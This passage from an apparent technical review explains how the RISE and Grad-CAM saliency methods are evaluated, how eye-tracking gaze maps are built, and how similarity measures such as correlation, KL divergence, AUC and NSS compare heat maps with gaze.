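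The correction requires a mask generator that sets each cell independently, as RISE does. With the six fixed pairs above, hiding cell 3 makes cells 1 and 2 more likely to be visible, so the subtraction gives cell 3 a score of −0.27. If we instead use all sixteen combinations of the four cells, the original scores are 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.45, and the corrected scores are 0.50, 0.30, 0 and 0. Both sets become 1, 0.6, 0 and 0 after rescaling. The two sets always match after rescaling, because the correction subtracts the same amount from every pixel and multiplies the result by a constant. The correction therefore matters only to users who keep the zero point, for instance by setting negative values to zero as Grad-CAM does. In *RISEScoring*, xaitk-saliency's software implementation of RISE, the correction is optional and off by default.

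RISE maps can also include evidence not specific to the class. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) studies images in which one object partly covers another. RISE may highlight the covering object if it belongs to a class that the network knows, so the researchers use a contrastive version that shows evidence for only one class.

### Cost and sampling noise

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per picture for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. Each mask requires a forward pass, while Grad-CAM needs only one forward and one backward pass per map. In *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data*, Bayer, Münch and Arens (2021) measured 0.1 seconds for a Grad-CAM map and 32 seconds for a RISE map with 5,000 masks. Their network located objects in street scenes, but the ratio should be similar for classifiers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*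 (2026) notes that RISE is easy to run in parallel because each masked picture can be processed independently. Computing time remains a problem for very large images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) suggests coarser masks as a compromise for whole microscope slides.

Since RISE uses only a sample of the possible masks, two runs on the same picture give different maps. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many masks. In the four-cell example with independently drawn cells, the background scores 0.45 and cell 2 scores 0.60. With 32 masks, the average for a background cell comes from about 16 masked pictures and has a standard error of about 0.07, roughly half the gap between the two scores. With 8,000 masks, the standard error is below 0.005.

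*GeoXplain* (2026) measured this effect on weather-forecasting models. Maps from independent draws had an average correlation of about 0.06 with 32 masks and about 0.68 with 1,024. The check covered only nine cases, and weather fields differ from photographs, but it suggests that a few hundred masks may be far too few. Petsiuk and colleagues also show photographs in which RISE found the important features but left noise in the background, and they report more trouble with objects of varying sizes.

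The right number of masks depends on the grid size. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) reports that maps from grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side stabilise quickly but are imprecise. Grids with more than 12 cells per side give noisy maps unless there are more than 10,000 masks, partly because a small visible patch seldom contains a whole feature. Sakowicz also replaced the squares with irregular polygons, which modestly improved insertion and deletion scores in all settings but helped to locate objects only when the hidden areas were large. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes a more efficient alternative from 2022, which measures the statistical dependence between mask and output instead of averaging.

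### The insertion and deletion tests

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two tests of faithfulness along with RISE. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their heat-map score, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. If the output depends on the highest-scored pixels, the probability drops early. The result is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, so lower is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise early, so a larger area is better.

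For the four-cell picture, the RISE map ranks cell 1 first, cell 2 second and the others last. Deleting the cells in that order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.25. Deleting them in reverse order gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, with an area of 0.70. Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so the raised background of a RISE map doesn't affect the result.

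The two tests remove pixels differently because each kind of removal has drawbacks. If the insertion test added pixels to a plain background and the visible area happened to be oval, the network might classify the picture as a balloon. Starting from a blurred copy makes this less likely. The deletion test sets pixels to a constant value instead, because blurring a small area has little effect if the network can infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

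On the ImageNet validation pictures, RISE had the best average in both tests for both networks:

| Method | ResNet50, deletion | ResNet50, insertion | VGG16, deletion | VGG16, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding-window occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

LIME hides random segments of the image and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. RISE clearly led on insertion, beating Grad-CAM by about 0.05 on both networks. The gaps on deletion are much smaller. For VGG16, RISE was only 0.003 ahead of LIME, and RISE's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.0025.

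The tests also resemble RISE, which scores a pixel by the class probability when other pixels are hidden. The tests hide pixels and measure the same probability, whereas Grad-CAM uses the derivatives of the logit at the intact picture. Some of RISE's advantage may therefore come from its similarity to the tests.

Petsiuk and colleagues also used the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside a box that people have drawn around the named object. With VGG16, RISE hit 87.3 per cent of the time on PASCAL VOC 2007, compared with 80.0 for the best of the methods that use the network's internals. On the harder COCO collection, the figures were 50.7 and 49.6. With ResNet50, RISE was slightly behind CAM, at 88.9 against 90.6 per cent on PASCAL VOC and 55.6 against 58.4 on COCO. Grad-CAM was not in this comparison, but on a ResNet50 it gives the same map as CAM apart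 from the ReLU, so it would presumably have done about as well. Petsiuk and colleagues' own objection to human benchmarks applies to the pointing game, because it measures localisation.

Later tests comparing RISE with Grad-CAM gave mixed results. In Bayer and colleagues' experiments on object detection, RISE did better on deletion for every kind of camera. The difference was largest for far-infrared pictures, where RISE scored 0.17 and Grad-CAM 0.53, and some of Grad-CAM's maps were almost empty after the ReLU. In *ViT-CX*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) found that RISE did better on insertion and Grad-CAM did better on deletion for each of three vision transformers. On ViT-B, RISE scored 0.581 on insertion and 0.234 on deletion, compared with 0.456 and 0.212 for Grad-CAM. In the pointing game, RISE did better on ViT-B, with 73.3 per cent against 50.5, but Grad-CAM did better on the other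 two.

The insertion and deletion tests can disagree when several parts of a picture are each enough for recognition. Restoring any one of these parts raises the probability quickly, but deletion lowers it only once all of them are gone. Xie and colleagues report that this situation is common with vision transformers.

### Uneven coverage

For each pixel, RISE adds up the probabilities from the masks that show it and divides by the expected number of such masks, which is the same for every pixel. But in any finite sample, some pixels are visible more often than others. Suppose six masks all give a probability of 0.9, and the expected number is three. A cell visible in three masks scores $0.9\times3/3=0.9$ and a cell visible in two scores $0.9\times2/3=0.6$, although the average probability when visible is 0.9 for both.

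Xie and colleagues call this pixel coverage bias. They define the coverage $\rho(i)$ as the average value of the masks at pixel $i$, and they split the sum in the formula into two parts, using the mean probability $\mu$ over all masks:

$$\sum_{k}p_kM_k(i)=\sum_{k}(p_k-\mu)M_k(i)+\mu N\rho(i)$$

The first part depends on how the output changes with the mask, and the second only on how often the pixel was visible. When the network recognises the object under nearly every mask, the differences $p_k-\mu$ are small and $\mu$ is close to 1, so the map mostly shows how often each pixel was visible.

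Dividing by the actual coverage $\rho(i)$ instead of the expected coverage corrects this. The second part then becomes $\mu N$, which is the same for every pixel, so rescaling removes it. Qi and colleagues applied this correction to RISE in their eye-tracking study and called the result PCB-RISE. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes the division by $\mathbb{E}[M]$ in the original formula as a correction for how often each pixel stays visible, but $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the same for every pixel, so dividing by it cannot correct for differences between them.

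The bias from uneven coverage is usually small when RISE uses thousands of masks. When half the cells stay visible, a pixel's coverage varies by roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its expected value, or about 1.1 per cent with 8,000 masks. In Hatakeyama and colleagues' map, with scores from 0.375 to 0.550, this would produce errors of about 0.005, or 3 per cent of the range. The errors matter more when the probability is high under almost every mask, because the range of scores is much narrower.

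Xie and colleagues found a much larger effect for their own method, which uses about 70 masks made from a transformer's internal activations. These masks overlap heavily, so they cover the image very unevenly. Without the correction, the average deletion score worsened from 0.211 to 0.303 and pointing-game accuracy fell from 86.9 to 74.4 per cent. RISE's masks are random and far more numerous, so PCB-RISE probably improves on RISE by less than this.

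### Masked pictures and training pictures

A photograph with half its area blacked out is unlike anything in a classifier's training data, so the network's output for it may be arbitrary. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) cite a handwritten-digit classifier that gave an answer with 91 per cent confidence for pure noise. If RISE averages outputs like this, its map may show how the network reacts to black patches instead of how it recognises a horse. *Missingness bias in model debugging* found that blacking out pixels shifts the outputs towards unrelated classes and makes it harder for the network to use the parts that remain visible. It also found that LIME's explanations became inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

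In an example from Xie and colleagues, a mask hid a goldfish and left the background visible, but the transformer still gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973 because the blacked-out pixels formed the outline of a fish. The probability fell to 0.005 when they added weak random noise to the hidden area. The mask had this outline because they made it from the network's own activations, which followed the shape of the fish. RISE's coarse random cells would rarely trace an animal's outline, so the example is weaker evidence against RISE than against methods that use masks like this one.

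RISE is partly protected from this distortion because it compares pixels with one another. If blacking out half the picture lowered the probability by the same amount whichever half was hidden, every pixel's score would fall equally and the rescaled map would stay the same. The distortion harms the map when it depends on which parts are hidden, as it did with the goldfish. The smooth edges of RISE's masks also remove one source of false evidence, but the large dark areas remain.

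Several researchers have tried to correct the problem instead. Qiu and colleagues multiply the class probability for each masked picture by a score for how normal the picture looks. A separately trained network compares the picture's features with those typical of each class and reports the highest similarity, $h$. The score is

$$s=\frac{h(\text{masked})-h(\text{blank})}{h(\text{original})-h(\text{blank})}$$

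with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. A masked picture that resembles a blank one therefore gets almost no weight. Qiu and colleagues report better maps from this version, RISE+, on both computational measures and tests with people. But it needs training data and a second network, which gives up some of RISE's simplicity. A picture may also get a low score simply because the mask hides the object, and the class probability already reflects that.

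Another approach fills the hidden areas with plausible content from an image generator. Qiu and colleagues object that this is slow and that a picture that looks realistic to people may still differ from the training data. The heat map would also depend partly on what the generator produced.

Adding noise to the hidden pixels, as in the goldfish example, takes much less computation, but it has not clearly improved maps from random masks. Xie and colleagues tested 5,000 random masks on the transformer DeiT-B with both the noise and the coverage correction. Compared with ordinary RISE, the deletion score improved from 0.366 to 0.323, but the insertion score worsened slightly, from 0.759 to 0.734.

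The insertion and deletion tests have the same weakness, since they also feed the network pictures unlike those it was trained on. Qiu and colleagues call this a fundamental flaw of such tests and apply their normality score to them too. A good deletion score therefore cannot show that RISE avoids this problem, because black patches may distort the map and the test in similar ways.

With a vision transformer, one can hide patches by leaving out their tokens, so the network receives no black pixels. *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, 2023) adapts RISE in this way and reports better results than other methods for transformers on several measures, including insertion, deletion and the pointing game. Convolutional networks such as ResNet50 can't use this approach because they need a value for every pixel.

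## How are eye movements turned into a gaze map?

To make a gaze map, researchers record where the eyes point, identify the fixations in the recording, mark them on the picture and blur the marks. Their choices at each step affect how well the gaze map matches a heat map.

### Recording the eyes

Most eye trackers are video cameras. Infrared light makes a small reflection on the front of the eye, and software estimates the direction of gaze from the positions of the pupil and the reflection. *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* describes this as the dominant technique.

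An eye tracker has to be calibrated for each viewer, because the pupil does not point exactly where the person is looking, and the difference varies from person to person. The viewer looks at targets in known places on the screen so that the software can match camera images of the eye to those places. Calibration typically uses between one and 13 targets (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025, *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3*). The viewer then looks at a second set of targets to check the result. The error is the distance between a target and the average gaze position that the tracker reports for it (Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues, 2026, *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*). Both steps assume that the viewer really looks at the targets.

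Researchers give this error in degrees of visual angle, a measure of how large something appears to the eye. At a distance of 60 centimetres, one degree covers about one centimetre of screen. Most screen-based trackers are accurate to about half a degree. In van Dyck and colleagues' experiment, pictures 224 pixels wide filled 11.52 degrees, so half a degree was about 10 pixels. Grad-CAM's cells in ResNet50 are 32 pixels wide, so a good tracker locates gaze more finely than Grad-CAM locates evidence.

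The error in measured gaze position can grow during a session if the viewer's head moves. A change in pupil size can also look like a gaze shift, sometimes of several degrees. Blinks can remove up to about 10 per cent of the recording.

Eye trackers take between 30 and 2,000 samples per second. *From zero to lab* recommends at least 200 for general cognitive studies, but Nyström and colleagues consider 30 enough to tell which objects a person looked at. Fixations normally last more than 100 milliseconds, so at 30 samples per second even a short one is sampled about three times. Higher rates matter mainly for measuring the speed and timing of eye movements, which a gaze map doesn't show.

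### From samples to fixations

Between fixations, the eyes make quick jumps called saccades. A common way to detect them is to calculate the eye's speed between successive samples and count anything above a threshold as a saccade. In *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display*, Mairon and Ben-Shahar (2025) used their tracker's default threshold of 30 degrees per second, together with a limit on acceleration. They recorded 500 samples per second, so if software compared neighbouring samples directly, any shift of more than 0.06 degrees would exceed the speed threshold.

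Measurement noise can be large enough to split one fixation into two. In *GraFIX*, a velocity threshold produced 1,199 fixations from recordings in which human coders identified 973, and the average fixation was shorter, at 554 milliseconds compared with 675. A higher threshold avoids false saccades but misses small real ones. In *Detecting gaze shifts of moving observers in dynamic environments*, the threshold chosen for moving observers was about 150 degrees per second.

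Researchers then remove blinks, fixations outside the picture and fixations too short to be credible. For example, *Introducing the kollaR package* set a minimum fixation length of 60 milliseconds and merged successive fixations less than half a degree and 75 milliseconds apart. With these settings, two programs found 275 and 276 fixations in the same recordings, and the average length was about 280 milliseconds in both. Researchers may also exclude some viewers entirely, as Van Dyck and colleagues did with two people whose contact lenses kept the tracker from following their eyes precisely enough.

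*Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)* recommends that every study report its processing steps, but many do not. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* reviewed 23 studies of how people look at AI-generated material. Only nine clearly identified their method of detecting fixations, and only seven fully reported their thresholds.

### From fixations to a map

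A gaze map can count every fixation equally or weight each one by its duration. Weighting by duration makes the map less sensitive to the velocity threshold. If noise splits a fixation of 300 milliseconds into two of 150, the count doubles but the total duration stays the same. Van Dyck and colleagues added up the individual gaze samples, which has the same effect as weighting by duration.

Smoothing replaces each fixation with a round patch that fades outwards in the shape of a Gaussian, or bell curve. If fixation $j$ lies at $x_j$ and lasts $d_j$, the value of the gaze map at a point $x$ is

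$$G(x)=\sum_j d_j\,\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the patch. To count fixations equally, one sets every $d_j$ to 1. Researchers usually rescale the result, for instance so that the highest value is 1.

Suppose someone looking at a photograph of a horse fixates on the head for 300 milliseconds, then on the neck, two degrees to the right, for 200, and then on the tail, another four degrees to the right, for 400. With a Gaussian one degree wide, the head gets 300 from its own fixation and $200\,e^{-2}\approx27$ from the one on the neck. The tail has the highest value, 400, so the head's rescaled value is 327/400, or 0.82. The table gives the values for three widths.

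| Width ($\sigma$) | Head (0°) | Between head and neck (1°) | Neck (2°) | Back (4°) | Tail (6°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1° | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2° | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

With a blur of half a degree, the map has three separate spots. At one degree, the head and neck spots merge. At two degrees, the map is nearly flat, and its brightest point lies between the head and the neck, where the viewer never looked. If all fixations count equally, the peak lies between the head and the neck even at one degree, and the tail's value falls to 0.82.

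*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes a blur width of one degree of visual angle as common practice. It explains that blurring accounts for uncertainty in the tracker's position measurements and, when there are few viewers, helps to estimate where others would have looked. It also warns that the width can change similarity scores considerably. Van Dyck and colleagues used a width of 15 pixels, or about 0.8 degrees.

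The usual width has little theory behind it. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, tested smoothing methods by making a map from all viewers but one and measuring how well it predicted where the remaining viewer looked. A fixed width of one degree did so badly that they recommend abandoning it. They prefer a width that shrinks where fixations cluster and grows where they are sparse. However, their score heavily penalises a map that is almost zero where someone looked, so one-degree maps may do less badly on a simple correlation. In a visual search experiment, *Disentangling top-down vs. bottom-up and low-level vs. high-level influences on eye movements* (2018) used the same kind of test and found that widths between 0.7 and 1.1 degrees worked best.

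Studies that compare people with models can also smooth the two maps differently. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) blurred the gaze map by 30 pixels and the model's map by 60, because the model's map started from only 20 to 25 points. Some of the mismatch between such maps may come from the blur.

Finally, researchers add or average the viewers' maps, because one person makes too few fixations for a reliable map. In OSIE, a public collection of photographs with gaze data, 15 people looked at each picture for three seconds and made 9.3 fixations on average, which gives about 140 per picture. Pooling the maps can hide groups of viewers with different gaze patterns, so some studies cluster their viewers first.

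Rescaling each map to its own colour scale can also mislead. Agrawal and colleagues point out that it can make a nearly even spread of fixations look as "hot" as a tight cluster.

### What a gaze map leaves out

A gaze map adds up fixations without keeping their order. In the horse example, the table would be the same if the viewer had looked at the tail first. Mohamed Selim, Barz and colleagues (2024) call the full sequence of fixations and saccades a scanpath in *A review of machine learning in scanpath analysis for passive gaze-based interaction*.

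A gaze map also misses what people take in without looking at it directly. They can shift their attention without moving their eyes (covert attention), as when someone looks at a speaker while keeping track of the door. They can also recognise things in peripheral vision. In half of van Dyck and colleagues' trials, a picture appeared 12.93 degrees to one side of where the viewer was looking, and a noise pattern replaced it after 150 milliseconds. The viewer then had to name the object's category. In *Oculomotor behavior during non-visual tasks*, people exploring a picture took 262 milliseconds on average to start their first eye movement. The picture in those trials had therefore probably gone before most viewers could look directly at it.

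People also look at things without using them for the task they are doing. *Oculomotor behavior during non-visual tasks* recorded viewers' eye movements over pictures while they did mental arithmetic, which the pictures did not help with. They started moving their eyes later than when they explored the pictures, after 598 milliseconds, but their first fixations clustered more around the middle. A gaze map from these recordings would have bright areas unrelated to the arithmetic.

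A poor match between a heat map and a gaze map can come from the gaze map as well as from the classifier or the heat-map method.

### Centre bias and the starting point

People tend to look near the middle of a picture whatever it shows. This centre bias arises partly because photographers put their subjects in the middle, but Mairon and Ben-Shahar cite earlier work in which it persisted even when the visual features were mostly near the edges. Other causes are hard to separate in the usual laboratory set-up, because the middle of the picture is also the middle of the screen, straight ahead of the viewer, and often marked as the place to look first.

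Mairon and Ben-Shahar separated some of these possible causes of centre bias. Twenty people looked at a marker in one of nine places, and a photograph then appeared to the left or right, with its centre 3.4, 6.8 or 10.2 degrees from the marker. By the second fixation after the eyes left the marker, gaze was centred within half a degree of the middle of the photograph at all three distances. So the bias is towards the centre of the picture, wherever it appears on the screen. However, these were ordinary photographs, and subjects placed near the centre may have contributed.

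The central bias also scales with the picture. In *No robust evidence for an effect of head-movement propensity on central bias*, people viewed the same 84 images in two sizes, and their fixations were 0.49 times as far from the centre in the half-size versions. But shrinking a picture also moves its objects closer to the centre, so the same result would occur if people simply looked at the same objects.

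The bias is strongest at the start of viewing and levels off after a few seconds, according to *Task-dependence in scene perception*. Van Dyck and colleagues made one set of maps from only the first 150 milliseconds after the eyes entered the picture. That is shorter than a typical fixation, so these maps should show the bias more strongly than maps from several seconds of viewing.

Researchers often discard the fixation that is under way when the picture appears. Mairon and Ben-Shahar's results support this, since about 84 per cent of these fixations lay within one degree of the marker. But the starting point also affects later fixations. In *Start Position Strongly Influences Fixation Patterns during Face Processing*, the first fixation on a face fell near its centre but somewhat towards the starting point, and later fixations tended to fall on the side of the face opposite that point.

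Van Dyck and colleagues' viewers started by looking outside the picture, which avoids a central marker but introduces a horizontal bias. Mairon and Ben-Shahar found that the first saccade tended to stop short of the centre, on the side it came from. Van Dyck and colleagues found that their viewers' fixations spread slightly more horizontally than vertically, which they attribute to biases of this kind.

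Because of centre bias, a plain bright patch in the middle of the picture will resemble many gaze maps. A heat map may therefore match gaze fairly well just because the classifier's evidence is near the middle.

### Clicks, drawings and outlines

Many maps of "human attention" are made without an eye tracker. For example, the human maps that Selvaraju and colleagues compared with Grad-CAM came from people unblurring parts of an image with a mouse. *BubbleView* (Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2017) compared recorded gaze on 51 OSIE photographs with clicks that each sharpened a small area. The correlation between the two maps was 0.81 with 12 participants clicking and 0.84 with 54. The clicks predicted fixations about 80 per cent as well as other viewers' gaze did, and this was projected to reach only 82 per cent with unlimited participants. Agreement was higher, at about 90 per cent, for charts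 and diagrams that people had to describe.

Clicking is slower and more deliberate than looking. Kim and colleagues recorded 1.3 clicks per second, compared with 3.1 fixations. Letting people move a sharp window continuously did not improve the results, which were 75 to 78 per cent. In *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018), mouse data from 90 people predicted gaze less accurately than the eye movements of 10 viewers did. In *Saliency Revisited* (2017), Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues found that mouse data are more spread out than gaze and vary more between people. They consider mouse data acceptable for training models that predict gaze but less reliable for evaluating those models.

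If mouse data matched gaze data about as well in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison as on Kim and colleagues' photographs, using a mouse can't be the main reason for the low correlation with Grad-CAM. But the two studies used different tasks and measures, so this inference is only rough.

Other substitutes are made by asking people which parts of a picture matter. In the online game ClickMe, players mark parts of a picture to help a neural network recognise the object. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* uses the resulting maps. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) tested them by revealing parts of pictures to people who had to detect animals quickly. The parts marked in ClickMe were more useful than those from SALICON, a collection of maps made by having people unblur pictures with a mouse.

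Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) studied a similar game, Clicktionary, in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* The players' maps agreed with one another but did not correlate with measures of how conspicuous each part of the picture was. The researchers infer that the maps differ from what drives eye movements. This evidence is indirect because conspicuousness is only one influence on where people look.

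The regions people mark by hand on an image depend heavily on the instructions. In *AutoSIGHT*, Dowling, Porubcin and Czajka (2025) criticise earlier work in which people had to mark exactly five regions of an iris image that supported their decision. Someone who had relied on two would have had to invent three more. Dowling and colleagues recommend eye tracking as the more natural method.

An object outline shows only where the object is, so it gives a horse's flank the same value as its head. ClickMe players, by contrast, favoured the face or front of an object. A heat map that covers the whole horse evenly would match the outline perfectly but could differ greatly from a gaze map concentrated on the head.

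## How is the similarity of two maps measured?

Researchers compare heat maps with gaze maps by computing one number for each pair and averaging it over many pictures. Different measures penalise different mistakes, so a heat map can score well on one and badly on another.

A four-cell picture is enough to show this. If people spend 60 per cent of their viewing time on the first cell, 30 per cent on the second and 5 per cent on each of the others, the gaze map is (0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05). Heat map A is (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), which is bright in the two cells people viewed most and zero elsewhere. Heat map B is (0.3, 0.2, 0.25, 0.25), which is nearly even and has its lowest value in the second cell. In the formulas below, $H_i$ and $G_i$ are the values of the heat map and the gaze map at pixel $i$, $n$ is the number of pixels, and a bar marks an average.

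### Correlation and cosine similarity

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two maps rise and fall together:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (H_i-\bar H)(G_i-\bar G)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (H_i-\bar H)^2\,\sum_i (G_i-\bar G)^2}}$$

The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and unrelated maps score about 0. Adding a constant to a map or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the score, so the two maps must have the same dimensions but can have different ranges of values. Map A scores 0.99 and map B scores 0.47.

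Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks, so it depends only on the order of the pixels. Map A gets a perfect 1 because it ranks the cells in the same order as the gaze map, and map B gets 0.33. In a real gaze map most pixels are dark, and their order counts as much as the order of the bright ones, so sampling noise in the background of a RISE map can affect this score considerably. Studies do not always make clear which correlation they used. Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues (2022) name Spearman's in *Visual Explanation of Black-Box Model*, but the formula they give is Pearson's, with no ranking step.

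Cosine similarity leaves out the subtraction of the averages:

$$\cos(H,G)=\frac{\sum_i H_iG_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i H_i^2\,\sum_i G_i^2}}$$

Neither map has negative values, so the result can't fall below 0, and a map with no information can score high. In the example, a uniform map, with 0.25 in every cell, scores 0.74, and Map B's 0.78 is only 0.04 above that.

### Divergence between distributions

Kullback-Leibler divergence treats both maps as probability distributions, so researchers first divide each map by its sum. It then measures how poor a forecast of people's gaze the heat map would be:

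$$D(G\,\|\,H)=\sum_i G_i\ln\frac{G_i}{H_i}$$

Identical maps score 0, and higher scores are worse, with no upper limit. The score is infinite if the heat map is zero anywhere people looked, so researchers replace zeros with a small constant $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$, map A scores 1.23, map B 0.38 and the uniform map 0.42. Map A is almost perfect by correlation but scores worse here than the uniform map, which contains no information, because its two zero cells add 1.31 to its score even though together they received only a tenth of the viewing time.

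The choice of $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary, and it can decide the ranking. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* gives a constant of about $2.2\times10^{-16}$ for the MIT Saliency Benchmark, a public ranking of models that predict gaze. With that constant, map A would score 3.23. With 0.001, it would score 0.31 and beat map B. The formula weights each pixel by the gaze map, so swapping the gaze map and the heat map also changes the scores. After the swap, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.52.

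Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each map with the average of the two, $M=\tfrac12(G+H)$, which is above zero wherever either map is:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(G,H)=\tfrac12 D(G\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(H\,\|\,M)$$

With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1. Map A scores 0.06, map B 0.15 and the uniform map 0.16. Stefani and colleagues subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity, which would be 0.94, 0.85 and 0.84 for these maps. They also use a chi-square similarity, $1-\sum_i (H_i-G_i)^2/(H_i+G_i)$, which ranges from −1 to 1.

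Both similarities can approach 1 while Pearson's correlation is near 0. This happens when two maps are nearly even and their small variations are unrelated. For example, the maps (0.26, 0.24, 0.26, 0.24) and (0.26, 0.26, 0.24, 0.24) have a Jensen-Shannon similarity above 0.999 and a correlation of exactly 0.

### Scores at the fixations

Two measures use the fixations themselves instead of a smoothed gaze map, so their scores do not depend on how much the researchers smoothed the gaze data.

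The first is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC. The curve comes from lowering a brightness threshold step by step and plotting the share of fixations above it against the share of comparison places above it. The area under this curve is the probability that the heat map is brighter at a random fixation $f$ than at a random comparison place $q$, with ties counting half:

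$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(H_f>H_q)+\tfrac12P(H_f=H_q)$$

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If the comparison places are spread evenly over the whole picture, map A scores 0.74 and map B 0.61. The gaze map itself would also score only 0.74, because people sometimes look at places that get little attention overall. Like Spearman's correlation, AUC depends only on how a map ranks places, but the brightest areas largely determine it, and a faint false background lowers it only slightly.

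Normalised scanpath saliency, or NSS, rescales the heat map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then averages its values at the $F$ fixations:

$$\mathrm{NSS}=\frac1F\sum_{f=1}^{F}\frac{H_f-\bar H}{\sigma_H}$$

An NSS of 1 means that people looked, on average, at places where the heat map was one standard deviation above its mean. Map A scores 0.90 and map B scores 0.42. NSS is closely related to Pearson's correlation, but its maximum depends on how concentrated the fixations are. In this example, the gaze map itself would score 0.91.

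### Overlap and absolute error

Dice overlap compares regions, so researchers first apply a threshold to each map. If $X$ and $Y$ are the sets of pixels that remain,

$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\,|X\cap Y|}{|X|+|Y|}$$

which is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't touch. Suppose we keep every cell with at least half of its map's maximum. That leaves two cells of the gaze map, one of map A and all four of map B, and both heat maps score 0.67. The uniform map does too. If we instead keep the two brightest cells of each map, A scores 1 and B 0.5.

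Mean absolute error, which van Dyck and colleagues used, is the average difference between the maps:

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_i|H_i-G_i|$$

Both maps need to be on the same scale, usually 0 to 1. After rescaling, map A has an error of 0.03 and map B has an error of 0.36, the same as an entirely black map would have. Since most of a typical gaze map is dark, a low error may only mean that the heat map is mostly dark too.

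| Measure | Preparation | Map A | Map B | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | none | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Spearman's correlation | ranks | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | common zero point | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence (lower is better) | sum to one, replace zeros | 1.23 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is better) | sum to one | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
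| AUC | fixations and comparison places | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| NSS | fixations, standardised heat map | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Dice overlap | threshold at half the maximum | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | rescale to 0–1 | 0.03 | 0.36 | – |

The zeros for the uniform map are a convention. Correlation and NSS are undefined for a map without variation, and such a map can't be rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

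### Zeros in Grad-CAM and the background in RISE

Like map A, Grad-CAM maps are exactly zero over large areas, because of the ReLU. Raw RISE maps have a background above zero, so a raw RISE map can get almost the same cosine similarity score as a uniform map.

Rescaling removes only part of this difference. Stefani and colleagues enlarge the heat map to the size of the picture, set negative values to zero, rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, and divide them by their sum. Most of a RISE map's background is still above zero after these steps.

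Adding a faint uniform background to a map can greatly change its divergence score. Mixing map A with a uniform map nine to one gives (0.7, 0.25, 0.025, 0.025). The Kullback-Leibler divergence falls from 1.23 to 0.03, while Pearson's correlation stays at 0.99. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* reports a similar effect on real data. When the researchers set a random quarter of the brighter-than-average pixels in gaze maps to zero, the correlation with the intact maps was still 0.85, but the divergence was 2.55, worse than the 2.09 of a uniform map.

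Comparing Grad-CAM with RISE by Kullback-Leibler divergence may therefore reflect the maps' background values more than the places they highlight. In Muddamsetty and colleagues' comparison with gaze, RISE scored better on this measure, while Grad-CAM scored better on AUC and the study's correlation measure. Zeros in the Grad-CAM maps would produce that pattern, although the study did not test this explanation. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* recommends Pearson's correlation or NSS for maps that were not meant as probabilities, and that advice seems to fit heat maps well.

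### Resolution and blur

Van Dyck and colleagues noticed that the brightest points of their Grad-CAM maps fell on a grid, while fixations could fall anywhere. The grid had 7 by 7 positions for ResNet18 and 4 by 4 for vNet, their network with progressively larger filter areas. With seven cells across 224 pixels, the centre of the correct cell can be 16 pixels from the true peak both horizontally and vertically, and with four cells it can be 28. The researchers suspected that this mismatch limited how low the mean absolute error could go. RISE also starts from a coarse grid, but its random shifts allow a peak at any pixel.

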